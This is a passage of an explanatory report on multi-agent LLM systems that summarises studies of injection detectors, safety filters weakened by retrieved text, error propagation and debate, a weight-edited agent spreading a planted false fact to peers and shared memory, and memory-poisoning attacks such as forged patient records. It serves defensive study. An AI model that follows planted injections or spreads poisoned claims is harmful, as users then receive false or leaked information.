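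The help desk could reduce this problem by checking each document once, when it enters the index. Employees would then review about 200 false alerts in the first check and a few more as new documents arrive, and users would not have to wait for the detector. Rai's results without the question suggest that this could work. The check would not cover the web pages that the researcher opens, because the system first sees those while handling a request.

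### How detectors perform on other people's tests

A detector's false alarm rate depends heavily on the kind of text it checks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 small detectors and two larger models on the text that tools return to agents, such as calendar entries and bank records. It used two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and an older injection benchmark, BIPIA. The table shows six of the 17 models. The last three columns give the share of attacks each model catches when its threshold is set to allow 1% false alarms.

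| Detector | Parameters | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged at the default setting | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 184M | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 184M | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 279M | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 308M | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prismor | 1.5B | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
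| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 8B | Not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

ProtectAI v2 had a false-alarm rate of 7.0% in Rai's test and 30.1% here. PIGuard also flagged harmless texts, including a message confirming a password change. An agent usually needs several tool outputs to finish a task, so a false alarm is more likely per task than per output. AgentDojo has about 3.5 outputs per task, and if each had an independent 30.1% chance of a false alarm, ProtectAI would interrupt 1 − 0.699^3.5, or about 71%, of harmless tasks. The measured figure was 69.1%.

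Scores on one benchmark poorly predicted scores on another. PIGuard did best on BIPIA, but its training data included 1,116 complete examples from that benchmark. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks after training on text that resembled tool outputs, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the three benchmarks. The prompted 8B model caught fewer attacks than the much smaller Horizon-Labs detector on all three benchmarks. These rates probably overstate how well every detector would perform, because Liu chose the thresholds on the test data and used only fixed attacks.

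Training also mattered more than size in tests by Chen and colleagues, from the search company Perplexity and two universities. They trained a 0.8B detector on pairs of web pages that were identical except for an injection, so it could not rely on differences in topic or layout. On HTML pages, their accuracy figures imply that it caught about 98% of injections, and it wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages. GPT-6 Astra, prompted to do the same job, caught about 97% but wrongly flagged 14.3% of harmless pages. Prompted Llama 3.1 8B caught only about 11% of injections. The small detector was less accurate on other formats, and the test pages came from the same collection as its training data, so Liu's warning applies here too.

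A model that can detect an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues found that some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but followed the same injection during a task. A company therefore can't assume that a good detector will also be a safe agent.

### Safety filters and retrieved text

Many systems also have a content filter that judges whether a question or reply is harmful. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025; first circulated as *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?*) tested whether harmless retrieved text changes these judgments. The filters were Llama Guard 2 and 3 (8B each), Llama Guard 4 (12B), and OpenAI's open models GPT-oss-20B and 120B. Each filter judged 6,795 harmful questions twice, once alone and once with five passages from Wikipedia.

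On average, adding the passages reversed the judgment of a question in 10.9% of cases, and 72% of these reversals turned a correct judgment into a wrong one. For replies, the judgment changed in 8.4% of cases, and when the researchers checked 150 of those changes by hand, they found that 64% were for the worse. A single passage was enough to cause most of the effect.

The passages tended to shift the filters' judgments of questions towards "safe", which made them miss more harmful questions but corrected some false alarms on harmless ones. She et al. suggest that the filters may associate encyclopedic text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when the input becomes complicated. They did not establish which explanation is right.

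Larger filters were not always more stable. GPT-oss-120B was among the most stable in both tests, but Llama Guard 4 changed its judgment of questions more often (24%) than the two smaller Llama Guards. Giving GPT-oss-120B more time to reason reduced changes by only about 0.5 points for questions and 1.5 for replies. Telling the filters to ignore the passages usually reduced changes, but for four of the five filters, a larger share of the remaining changes to question judgments were for the worse.

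The help desk can avoid much of this problem by giving its content filter only the question and the reply, and checking the passages with a separate injection detector. The filter would still make the errors it makes on plain text, so the company should measure its missed cases and false alarms on real help-desk messages, formatted exactly as the filter will receive them.

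## How errors grow or shrink between agents

An error can spread through a multi-agent system without an attacker. Suppose the help desk's researcher misreads a contract number while working on the March invoice. The writer might notice that the number doesn't match the customer's message, or might copy it into the reply. How often the reply is wrong depends on both how often the researcher makes mistakes and how later agents respond to them.

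### Running the same task twice

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure how each agent responds to an error and use the results to predict the effect on the whole system. They run the system twice on the same question with the same settings and insert an error into one of the runs. A separate language model, the observer, compares the two runs and scores how much each agent's input and output differ between them. This score, the discrepancy, ranges from 0 (no difference) to 1. The observer scores four kinds of error separately: false facts, invented content, departures from the source, and irrelevant material.

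Their model, REPA, describes each call to an agent with two equations:

*x* = *Af* + *e*₁

*y* = *Mx* + *e*₂

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *z* | The discrepancy at the point where the researchers insert the error |
| *f* | The discrepancies that can reach this agent: *z*, if the agent receives the inserted error directly, and the output discrepancies of the agents whose messages it reads |
| *A* | The input-assembly map: how strongly each part of *f* affects the agent's input |
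| *x* | The discrepancy in the agent's input |
| *M* | The agent-response map: how strongly each kind of error in the input affects each kind of error in the output |
| *y* | The discrepancy in the agent's output |
| *e*₁, *e*₂ | Whatever the two equations fail to explain |

The lower-case letters stand for lists of numbers, and *A* and *M* are grids of numbers (matrices). *M* can link different kinds of error. For example, a false date in the input might lead an agent to invent an explanation for it.

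Yu and colleagues estimate *A* and *M* for each agent on one set of questions, using a regression that allows no negative values, and test the predictions on other questions. REPA starts from *z*, predicts the first agent's output discrepancy, passes it to the next agent, and continues to the final answer. Written as one formula, the predicted change in the final answer is

*C*(*I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *Wᴸ*)*MBz*.

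The terms apply from right to left. *B* passes the inserted error to the agents that receive it directly, and *M*, which now holds every agent's response map, turns it into changes in their outputs. *I* leaves those changes where they are, while *W* carries a change from one agent's output to the next agent's. *W*² covers routes with two such steps, and *Wᴸ* covers the longest route. *C* then selects the final answer. When agents work in several rounds, each call counts as a new agent, so no route can loop forever.

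### Three agents in a row

To simplify the calculation, suppose the planner, the researcher and the writer form a chain with only one kind of error. Each agent takes in the whole discrepancy from the one before (*A* = 1) and multiplies it by the same response *m*, so an initial discrepancy *z* becomes *z* × *m*³. The table uses *z* = 0.5.

| Discrepancy after | Response of 0.8 | Response of 1.2 |
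|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| Researcher | 0.320 | 0.720 |
| Writer | 0.256 | 0.864 |

A response below 1 shrinks the error (attenuation), and a response above 1 enlarges it (amplification). One agent that amplifies the error can cancel out the attenuation by the others. For example, responses of 0.8, 0.8 and 1.6 multiply to 1.024, so an initial error of 0.5 would end at 0.512.

The help desk's writer actually reads both the planner's steps and the researcher's notes. Suppose half of each one's discrepancy reaches the writer's input, and every agent has a response of 0.8. An error of 0.5 in the customer's message becomes 0.40 in the plan and 0.32 in the notes, so the writer's output has a discrepancy of

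0.8 × (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.32) = 0.288.

If the error comes from a web page that only the researcher reads, the plan is unaffected and the result is 0.8 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.16.

The connections between agents can enlarge an error even if every agent shrinks it. If 90% of each discrepancy reached the writer instead of half, the error in the customer's message would end at 0.8 × 0.9 × (0.40 + 0.32) ≈ 0.518, slightly larger than it was at the start.

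### What the linear model leaves out

Discrepancy measures how much an inserted error changes the output, so a value of 0.256 does not mean that the final answer has a 25.6% chance of being wrong. A small change, such as one wrong digit in a contract number, can make a reply useless, while a reply that loses several irrelevant sentences may still be correct. The run without the inserted error can also be wrong, in which case the change may be an improvement. Yu and colleagues therefore use a separate judge to decide whether final answers are correct.

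The model is also an approximation, since agents do not respond in exact proportion to the size of an error. A fourth agent with a response of 1.2 would raise 0.864 to 1.037, which is above the top of the scale. An agent might repeat a slightly wrong date but reject an impossible one. Because *A* and *M* contain no negative numbers, a second faulty message can only add to the predicted discrepancy. REPA therefore cannot represent a writer that notices two messages disagree and corrects both. It also predicts no change when nobody inserts an error, so it does not cover mistakes that agents introduce themselves.

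*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models the probability that an agent has accepted one false claim. In each round, an agent that has not accepted the claim has a probability *β* of accepting it from each accepting agent it reads, and an agent that has accepted it drops it at a rate *δ*. If all *n* agents read one another, a claim that few have accepted spreads when *β*(*n* − 1) > *δ*. With *β* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.2, it would die out between two agents but spread among four. Growth slows as fewer agents remain that have not accepted the claim, so the probability never exceeds 1. The researchers tested the model with planted errors.

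### Predictions for three Qwen models

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which uses about 10B of its 122B parameters for each token. The agents answered HotpotQA questions in six workflows: a sequence, parallel agents that vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop with a fixed number of rounds, and a mesh with many connections between agents.

For each model, the researchers ranked the test conditions by how sensitive the final output was to the inserted error, and compared this ranking with the predicted one. They also tried direct regression, which predicts the final change from the inserted error without accounting for the agents in between.

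| Model | Rank correlation, REPA | Rank correlation, direct regression | Average error, REPA | Average error, direct regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The mean correlation was 0.84 for REPA and 0.47 for direct regression, so measuring the separate agents greatly helps predict which conditions are worst. It helps much less with predicting the size of the effect, because an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. The same difference appeared across ten subject areas. REPA had a correlation of 0.93 and an average error of 0.02 for questions about DNA, but a correlation of 0.82 and an average error of 0.39 for photosynthesis.

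The observer's scores also add uncertainty. Yu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-v4-Pro's scores with those of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Agreement was 0.87 for changes in false facts and 0.60 for invented content, where 1 is perfect. But this check did not cover the earlier scoring method behind the predictions in the table. That method gave the observer information about the inserted error and told it not to use this as evidence. If the observer used it anyway, its scores for different agents may be more consistent than they should be.

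Estimates of how an agent responds also vary when they are based on only a few questions. Yu and colleagues recommend about 100 measurements per agent, which gave an uncertainty range roughly a fifth as wide as five measurements did.

### Whether the 9B model was more fragile

An inserted error did far more damage when it reached every agent that read the shared input than when it reached only one agent. Factual errors in the shared input lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points over the six workflows, while errors at one agent lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. When only one agent received the error, the others still had the original text, which probably let them ignore or correct the false version.

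The drop in accuracy also depended on the workflow. When the error was in the shared input, the 14B model's accuracy fell from 34% to 28% in the feedback workflow and from 38% to 8% in the mesh. Agents in a mesh may receive the same false claim from several others and treat the repetition as confirmation, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

These results do not show that the 9B model was more fragile. The three models' average losses ranged from 16 to 27 points. The 122B model lost between 21 and 33 points depending on the workflow, so the 16-point average must belong to one of the two smaller models. The 122B model also started with the highest accuracy, so it had more to lose. The tests differed in model version, prompts and workflow details, and Yu and colleagues warn that comparing the models doesn't isolate the effect of size.

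### Choosing which agent to help

Yu and colleagues also used REPA to choose one agent in each workflow to receive retrieved passages. With no errors inserted, accuracy averaged 19 points higher than without retrieval, and the system used 16% more tokens. Much of the accuracy gain may come from the passages themselves rather than from REPA's choice of agent, because the comparison system had no passages.

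A better test of REPA's choice of agents is to compare it with giving the same passages to the agents at the start of the workflow. REPA's choice was more accurate and used fewer tokens on all three models. Giving passages to every agent used almost twice as many tokens as giving them only to the agents REPA chose. It was 2 points more accurate on the 9B model, more accurate by a wider margin on the 14B model, and 4 points less accurate on the 122B model. The passages came from documents supplied with HotpotQA, so passages from a company's own index may help less.

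REPA can also help find a faulty agent. The researchers made one agent in each workflow return a placeholder instead of doing its job, then used REPA to separate that agent's failure from its effects on later agents. This identified the right agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a simpler method based on each agent's own change. In a related test, disabling agents lowered the 14B model's accuracy from about 32% to 17%, and restoring only the agent REPA selected raised it to 31%.

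A missing answer is much easier to notice than a plausible wrong one, so REPA might work less well on the misread contract number. REPA also compares a faulty run with a healthy run on the same task, so the help desk would need to keep healthy runs for its common requests.

### Errors that the models make themselves

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) mainly studied errors that nobody had inserted. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics including DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original request and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B, so the results do not show how small models behave.

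In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score (lower is better) fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. The last score was 64% of the first, equivalent to multiplying by about 0.8 at each step, much like the attenuating chain above. In the two-agent chains, the score fell from 0.413 to 0.345.

The researchers scored factual accuracy separately, and it also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769 over three agents. To explain the drop, they matched the claims in each answer with those in the next. The table shows what happened to the claims they tracked.

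| Change | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent corrected the claim | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Agent made a false claim less wrong | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Agent kept a false claim | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Agent made a false claim worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Agent deleted the claim | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Agent spoiled or needlessly removed a correct claim | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Agent changed the claim's meaning | 2.1% | 1.3% |

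Later agents corrected many claims, but they also deleted some. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, four of them false, and the next agent deletes two false claims and two true ones. The share of false claims falls from 40% to 33%, but the reader gets four true claims instead of six. At the help desk, a reply with fewer errors could be less useful if the writer leaves out the deadline for disputing an invoice.

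### How the hallucination score works

The score is not simply the share of false claims. A language model first splits an answer into single claims. One part of the score, *H*₁, compares each claim with a set of verified facts by the similarity of their vectors, and also penalises typical patterns of hallucination. For the other part, *H*₂, a language model judges whether each claim has support. The final score is

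*H* = *wH*₁ + (1 − *w*)*H*₂,

where the weight *w* increases as the claims become more similar to the verified facts.

This method can miss small but important errors. A sentence with the wrong year can be very similar to the correct sentence, for the same reason that a retriever can select a false passage. The high similarity gives *H*₁ more weight and the judge less, although the judge is more likely to detect the wrong year.

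The topic also affected scores more than the extra agents did. Average scores ranged from 0.265 for photosynthesis to 0.487 for black holes, a gap of 0.22, while adding two more agents lowered the score by 0.15.

### The order of the models

The main experiment seems to have run the models in the same order every time, because GPT-5.3's average score over all its answers matches the average for first answers, and Llama's matches the average for third answers. Part of the improvement along the chain may therefore come from Llama's answers scoring better than GPT-5.3's, rather than from models correcting earlier errors.

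A second experiment helps separate these effects. Jamshidi and colleagues tried all six orders of the three models. The table groups the results by the last model in the order, with two orders for each.

| Last model | Final hallucination score | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.263–0.271 | 0.769–0.772 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286–0.304 | 0.776–0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326–0.338 | 0.789–0.791 |

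The last model had a strong effect on the result because it writes the answer the user sees. But GPT-5.3 scored lower when it answered last than when it answered first, where it averaged 0.418, so reading earlier answers seems to have helped it. The paper gives no score for Llama working alone, so the size of the effect on Llama is unknown.

The orders with the lowest hallucination scores also had the lowest factual accuracy. A single agent with retrieval was more accurate than the three-agent chain (0.815 in one of the paper's tables and 0.798 in another, compared with 0.769 for the chain), but its hallucination score was higher. For questions with a factual answer, the help desk might gain more from better passages than from a second and third agent.

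### When small models correct one another

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) provides better evidence on small models. It tests 23 models with 0.6B to 109B parameters, 12 of them no larger than 9B. In a debate, each agent first answers alone, then reads the others' answers and may change its own. A majority vote decides the final answer.

Average accuracy on four sets of questions rose from 80.4% with one agent to 84.4% when three agents debated for three rounds. Taking nine separate answers from the same model and choosing the most common one gave 84.8%, so most of the benefit seems to come from having several attempts rather than from the discussion. The debates also took 1.6 times as long as this method and used 3.4 times as many tokens, because the agents repeatedly reread one another's answers.

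The discussion did correct more than it spoiled. In 7.6% of cases, an agent changed a wrong answer to a right one, and in 4.0% it did the opposite. The balance depends on how good the first answers are. If a share *p* of first answers is right, and a second agent corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *h* of the right ones, accuracy changes by

*c*(1 − *p*) − *hp*.

Suppose a reviewer at the help desk corrects 40% of the writer's wrong replies (*c*) and spoils 5% of its right ones (*h*). If the writer is right 80% of the time, the review raises accuracy to 84%. If the writer is right 95% of the time, accuracy falls to about 92%. The review lowers accuracy when the writer is right more than *c*/(*c* + *h*), or about 89%, of the time.

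A second review at the same rates would raise the 84% only to about 86%. In practice the gains may end sooner, probably because the errors that survive the first review are the hardest to fix. In Ferreira and colleagues' test of ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange of answers and did not improve further over five rounds.

### Agreement and mixed teams

An agent is much less likely to correct an error when most of the others share it. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 30.0%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in only 3.6%. Google and OpenAI have not published the sizes of these models, so the figures compare models by strength rather than by known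 parameter count.

Using different models can make it easier to overturn a wrong majority. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. Copies of one model probably have the same gaps in their knowledge, so they are more likely to agree on a wrong answer. The help desk's three agents would have this problem if they all ran on the same 8B model.

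Mixed teams still scored 1.04 percentage points lower on average when they debated than when the same models answered separately and voted. Members' ability mattered more than their variety. Debate accuracy was 93.7% for teams of three strong models, 87.0% for three middling ones and 75.6% for three weak ones. Instructing the agents to adopt different personalities usually lowered accuracy.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that adding weaker agents to a stronger one can lower the group's accuracy, and that accuracy can fall as a debate continues. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) asked models of 0.6B to 14B parameters to judge whether another model's answer was correct. Debate lowered accuracy in every combination they tried, whether the three agents were different models or copies of one. Letting three of the best judges vote without a debate added only 0.06 points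 to an accuracy of about 89%.

Ferreira and colleagues found cases where a team of weak and middling models beat its best member by at least 10 points, but having the models answer separately and then vote did even better in those cases. Mixing models seems to help most when they have similar ability and make different mistakes. A much weaker member mainly adds wrong answers that the others might accept.

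### Giving the next agent something to check

To correct an earlier agent's mistake, a later agent needs information that does not depend on that mistake, such as the original document, a tool's output or its own knowledge. Its own knowledge helps with general facts, such as those in the *Hallucination Cascade* experiments, but not with details like a customer's contract number, which a model would not have learned in training.

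Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, found that multi-agent systems performed significantly worse when messages between agents left out reasoning and verification. If the help desk's researcher passes on only a contract number, the writer has little choice but to repeat it. If the researcher also quotes the contract line containing the number, the writer can compare the two. Ordinary program code could also check the number against the customer's record, and the other agents' text would not bias the result.

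Voting is also possible for single facts. The company could have the researcher extract the contract number three times from the original document and send any disagreement to an employee. Free text, such as a whole email, is harder to vote on, and Ferreira and colleagues tested voting mainly on questions with short answers that a program could check.

Longer messages take up more of the next agent's context window. In Ferreira and colleagues' first runs, long debates filled the windows of five models that write out lengthy reasoning, and the agents returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. Debate at first appeared to be 1.84 points worse than voting on separate answers, but when the researchers reran the affected tests with larger windows, the difference was 0.06 points.

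They recommend a window large enough for the number of agents times the number of rounds times the length of each turn. Three agents that each write 2,000 tokens per round for three rounds would produce 18,000 tokens, too many for a 16,000-token window. On a device without enough memory for a longer window, the company would have to shorten the messages or use fewer rounds.

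## One altered agent and the memory it leaves behind

Somebody can change an agent's weights so that it makes the same false claim whenever a particular subject comes up. Other agents may accept the claim and repeat it. If the system saves their conversation and searches it later, it can retrieve the claim even after the altered agent has been removed.

*Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, July 2024) tested this sequence in an early experiment that combined agents with retrieval. It used Vicuna 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, which are now old models. Five agents, all based on the same model, took turns in a chat room where each could read every message. One of them had altered weights. The agents discussed a chosen subject for three rounds, and the researchers measured how often the four unaltered agents gave the false answer.

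The main results come from 1,000 statements in CounterFact, a collection that pairs true facts with false alternatives. In one false alternative, the baseball player Kenny Lofton plays football. A second collection, zsRE, contains questions such as what caused a particular person's death.

### Two changes to one model

One change trains the model to support its answers with detailed evidence. Ju and colleagues had the model answer each question twice, once briefly and once at length with several pieces of evidence. They then used DPO, the preference training described with the jailbreak tests, to make the longer type of answer more likely. The training rewards detail and does not check whether the evidence is true.

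The other change replaces a single fact. It relies on the idea that some layers of a language model work like a lookup table, in which the internal representation of a subject is the key and the layer returns a value that leads to the associated fact. The editing method ROME finds the subject's key, calculates a value that leads to the false answer, and adjusts one layer's weights so that the key returns this new value. The adjustment is meant to leave the model's other behaviour unchanged.

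The attacker cannot change any prompts in this experiment. All five agents receive the same kind of harmless instructions, so someone reviewing the instructions would find nothing wrong.

### What the other agents accepted

The table shows how often an unaltered model gave the false answer on CounterFact, depending on what was in its prompt.

| Text in the prompt | Vicuna 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
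|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| The false answer, without evidence | 47.7% | 75.7% | 96.0% |
| The false answer, with evidence invented by the same model | 87.1% | 90.6% | 96.7% |
| The three-round conversation | 42.3% | 38.4% | 50.9% |
| Ten stored messages, after the conversation | 40.5% | 40.4% | 50.7% |

In the conversations, the unaltered agents gave false answers about two times in five with Vicuna and Llama, and half the time with Gemma. On zsRE, the rates were 43.3% for Vicuna, 22.2% for Llama and 40.3% for Gemma. False answers became more common as the conversation went on.

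Persuasion training mattered mainly for Vicuna. Without it, the CounterFact rates were 23.1% for Vicuna, 36.0% for Llama and 47.3% for Gemma, so editing the fact alone caused most of the spread in Llama and Gemma. When the researchers reworded the CounterFact questions, the unaltered agents gave the false answer less often, 27% to 32% of the time. Rewording made little difference on zsRE.

The unaltered agents also seem to have influenced the altered one. The altered Vicuna agent gave the false answer 98.6% of the time on its own, but 62.7% of the time in the group. The altered Gemma agent's rate fell from 93.4% to 61.7%, while the altered Llama agent's rate barely changed.

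### Toxic claims, group size and speaking order

Ju and colleagues repeated the experiment with demeaning or harmful claims, such as that the baseball player was a beggar. These claims spread less. The unaltered agents gave the toxic answer 15% to 18% of the time on the CounterFact version and 10% to 11% on the zsRE version.

The researchers attribute the drop to safety training, which may make the unaltered agents resist such claims. But the altered agents also gave the toxic answers less often, in 25% to 37% of cases on CounterFact. The unaltered agents gave toxic answers 41% to 73% as often as the altered agents did, and ordinary false answers 48% to 82% as often. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from the altered agents failing to keep to the claim, and less from the others rejecting it.

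Group size was tested only with Vicuna on CounterFact. Unaltered agents gave false answers 45.8% of the time in a group of two, 41.2% in a group of three, 42.3% in a group of five and 28.8% in a group of ten. A larger group dilutes the altered agent's influence, but more agents can still give the false answer. On average, 1.7 of the four unaltered agents did so in a group of five, and 2.6 of the nine in a group of ten.

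In the main experiment, the altered agent always spoke first. A random speaking order spread the false answer further in all three models:

| Altered agent's position | Vicuna 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42.3% | 38.4% | 50.9% |
| Random | 48.7% | 56.6% | 55.6% |
| Last | 31.2% | 49.5% | 21.9% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that an agent spreads a claim further by speaking first than by speaking last, because the opening message influences everything after it. Speaking first did work better with Vicuna and Gemma, but with Llama, speaking last was 11 points more effective, so a company can't rely on a fixed speaking order as a defence.

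### After the conversation

Each conversation produced 15 messages, one from each of the five agents in each round. The researchers stored every message as a separate passage in a RAG system. An unaltered agent then answered questions using only the messages that the retriever selected.

With ten retrieved messages, the false-answer rates on CounterFact were almost the same as during the conversation. With one message, the rates were 40.4% for Llama, 38.5% for Gemma and 27.0% for Vicuna. Ten messages also reduced the share of questions Llama answered correctly, from 46.6% without any added text to 29.1%.

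The close match between the two stages may be partly luck. The retrieval test used about 200 questions, so each rate has a margin of error of roughly 7 points. On zsRE, the rate with ten messages was lower than during the conversation for Vicuna (31.5%) and Gemma (27.7%), and slightly higher for Llama (26.0%). For toxic claims on CounterFact, the rate fell to 3.8% for Vicuna but stayed at 17.2% for Llama and 20.8% for Gemma.

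The paper also describes the stored collection in two conflicting ways. In one description, the store holds 1,000 conversations, one of them about the fact in question. In the other, it holds 800, with another 200 kept for testing. The first is probably right, because a store without the conversations about the test facts could hardly have produced so many of the matching false answers.

Suppose the help desk's researcher agent runs on an altered model and gives 30 days as the deadline for disputing an invoice, when the real deadline is 60. The writer agent repeats the figure, and the system saves both agents' notes. Replacing the researcher's model would prevent new false notes, but the retriever would still find the old ones when the next customer asked about the deadline.

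### How far the experiment applies

The attacker needs full control of one agent's weights, which is much more access than corpus poisoning requires. An attacker could gain that control if a company downloads an altered model or lets another firm supply one of its agents.

All the agents were also told to discuss the fact the attacker had altered. In ordinary use, that subject might come up only occasionally, but a shared memory makes rare events matter more. If 2% of the help desk's conversations were about invoice deadlines, the chance that at least one of 200 saved conversations was about them would be 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%.

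The unaltered agents had no documents or tools to check the claim against. Without added text, they answered only 33% to 51% of the CounterFact questions correctly. An agent with access to the company's payment terms might do better if it checks them.

Ju and colleagues claim that the changes leave the altered model's general abilities intact, which would make the attack hard to notice. Scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU support this for Vicuna and Llama, whose original scores of 48.5% and 66.6% changed by less than 0.1 points. Gemma scored 13.7% both before and after, but this is weak evidence about whether the changes harmed it. Guessing on a test with four options would give about 25%, so the researchers' method was probably failing to read many of Gemma's answers.

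The MMLU test also used only five edited facts from each collection, and a broad test can miss damage to related knowledge. The altered Vicuna answered 33.1% of questions about related facts correctly, compared with 42.1% for the original. Llama improved on these questions and Gemma lost 1.5 points, so the side effects vary by model.

### Overlooked passages and adopted falsehoods

Llama 3 8B adopted 75.7% of the false answers that the researchers simply stated in its prompt. Yet in Pandey's retrieval experiment, a 7B model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it could not already answer, even when a passage contained the answer. The two experiments gave the models different tasks, which may explain why one model repeated so much false text while the other overlooked so much true text.

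A bare statement has the form of an answer, so the model only has to copy it, whereas in a passage it has to find the right phrase and recognise that it answers the question. Ju and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since Llama's rate fell from 75.7% with a bare statement to 40.4% with ten stored messages. But those messages could also include objections from other agents, so the extra reading may not explain the whole drop.

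The scoring also differed. Pandey accepted only exact matches, while Ju and colleagues must have used a more lenient rule, because 75.7% of Llama's answers matched the false fact and 37.8% matched the true one. These figures add up to 113.5%, so at least 13.5% of the answers counted as both. An answer could have counted as both by giving the true fact and mentioning the false one. Between 38% and 62% of the answers must have given only the false fact.

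A fairer comparison uses the same models. An and colleagues found that when the retrieved paragraphs contained the answer, Llama 3 8B answered about 65% of questions correctly and Gemma 7B 42.5%. Llama adopted bare falsehoods at close to the same rate, but Gemma adopted far more of them, 96.0%, and at least 79% of its answers gave only the false fact. The two tests used different questions, which could explain part of the difference for Gemma.

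The results suggest that small models use whatever text is easiest to turn into an answer, with little regard for whether it is true. A false statement has no advantage over an equally direct true one. This is dangerous in a system with memory because agents tend to save short conclusions, while the evidence against those conclusions sits in longer documents. A saved note that gives the deadline as 30 days could outweigh four pages of payment terms that give it as 60. To test this directly, researchers would need to give one model true and false answers, both as bare statements and inside passages, and score them all in the same way.

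### Poisoned memory without an altered agent

Later studies mostly examine the second half of Ju and colleagues' attack. An attacker gets false or malicious text into an agent's memory, usually through ordinary messages, and the studies measure what happens in later sessions. They confirm that stored text can change an agent's behaviour long after the attacker has left, but they do not test whether an agent with altered weights would spread a claim to other agents.

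*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on small models. They tested ten models on 1,227 cases, each with a false or malicious memory entry and a later task meant to make the model use it. Without a defence, the response matched the attacker's aim in 63.6% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 61.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 was no safer, at 66.9%, and GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 54.7%. When the memory contained no attack, every model completed more than 91% of the tasks correctly.

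Entries from other agents or tools did more harm than entries from users. Memory that kept text in intact chunks, much as Ju and colleagues stored whole messages, was more vulnerable than memory that summarised text or split it into separate facts. *MemoryDojo* (2026) likewise found that poisoning affected all five memory systems it tested, but to very different degrees. Four of the five stored some form of the poison almost every time, so the differences arose mainly from what happened after storage.

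Genuine entries can sometimes protect an agent's memory by being retrieved in place of false ones. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested an agent that answers questions about patient records and shares one memory among all its users. The attacker, an ordinary user, tried to make the agent return one patient's data when somebody asked about another. With Llama 3.1 8B and three entries retrieved per question, the attack succeeded 52.9% of the time when the memory was empty and never when it already held a few relevant genuine records. The attack succeeded 13.3% of the time when the agent retrieved five entries and 27.3% when it retrieved ten.

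The researchers expect a real hospital system, with millions of records, to be much harder to attack. This may be too optimistic, because the false record competes only with records that resemble the question, and a new patient may have none. The experiment also covered only one pair of patients. *SMSR* (2026) cites an attack in which ten planted records in a store of 110 produced a poisoned retrieval rate of 48%, far more than their 9% share of the store.

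Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, also found that a large number of genuine entries did not protect against false ones. He added 360 false memories, three for each of 120 questions, which made up only 1.2% of the store's entries. Each repeated its question's key words, and a false memory ranked first for every question. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 5, a large model, fell from 85.0% to 30.0%.

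Earlier work cited in the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that poison spread more readily through shared memory than through separate memories. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving more text, which helps agents with long tasks, also gives attackers more opportunities. The help desk could limit both risks by saving fewer notes and letting each agent search only the ones it needs.

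### Source labels

One defence is to label each memory entry with its source and give priority to entries from trusted sources. Gao and colleagues compared this with checks made before an entry reaches memory. The table shows how often the attack changed the agent's behaviour, averaged over all ten models, only two of which have fewer than 10B parameters.

| Defence | One harmful entry | Several entries that are harmful only together | An entry that waits for a certain task | All cases |
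|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
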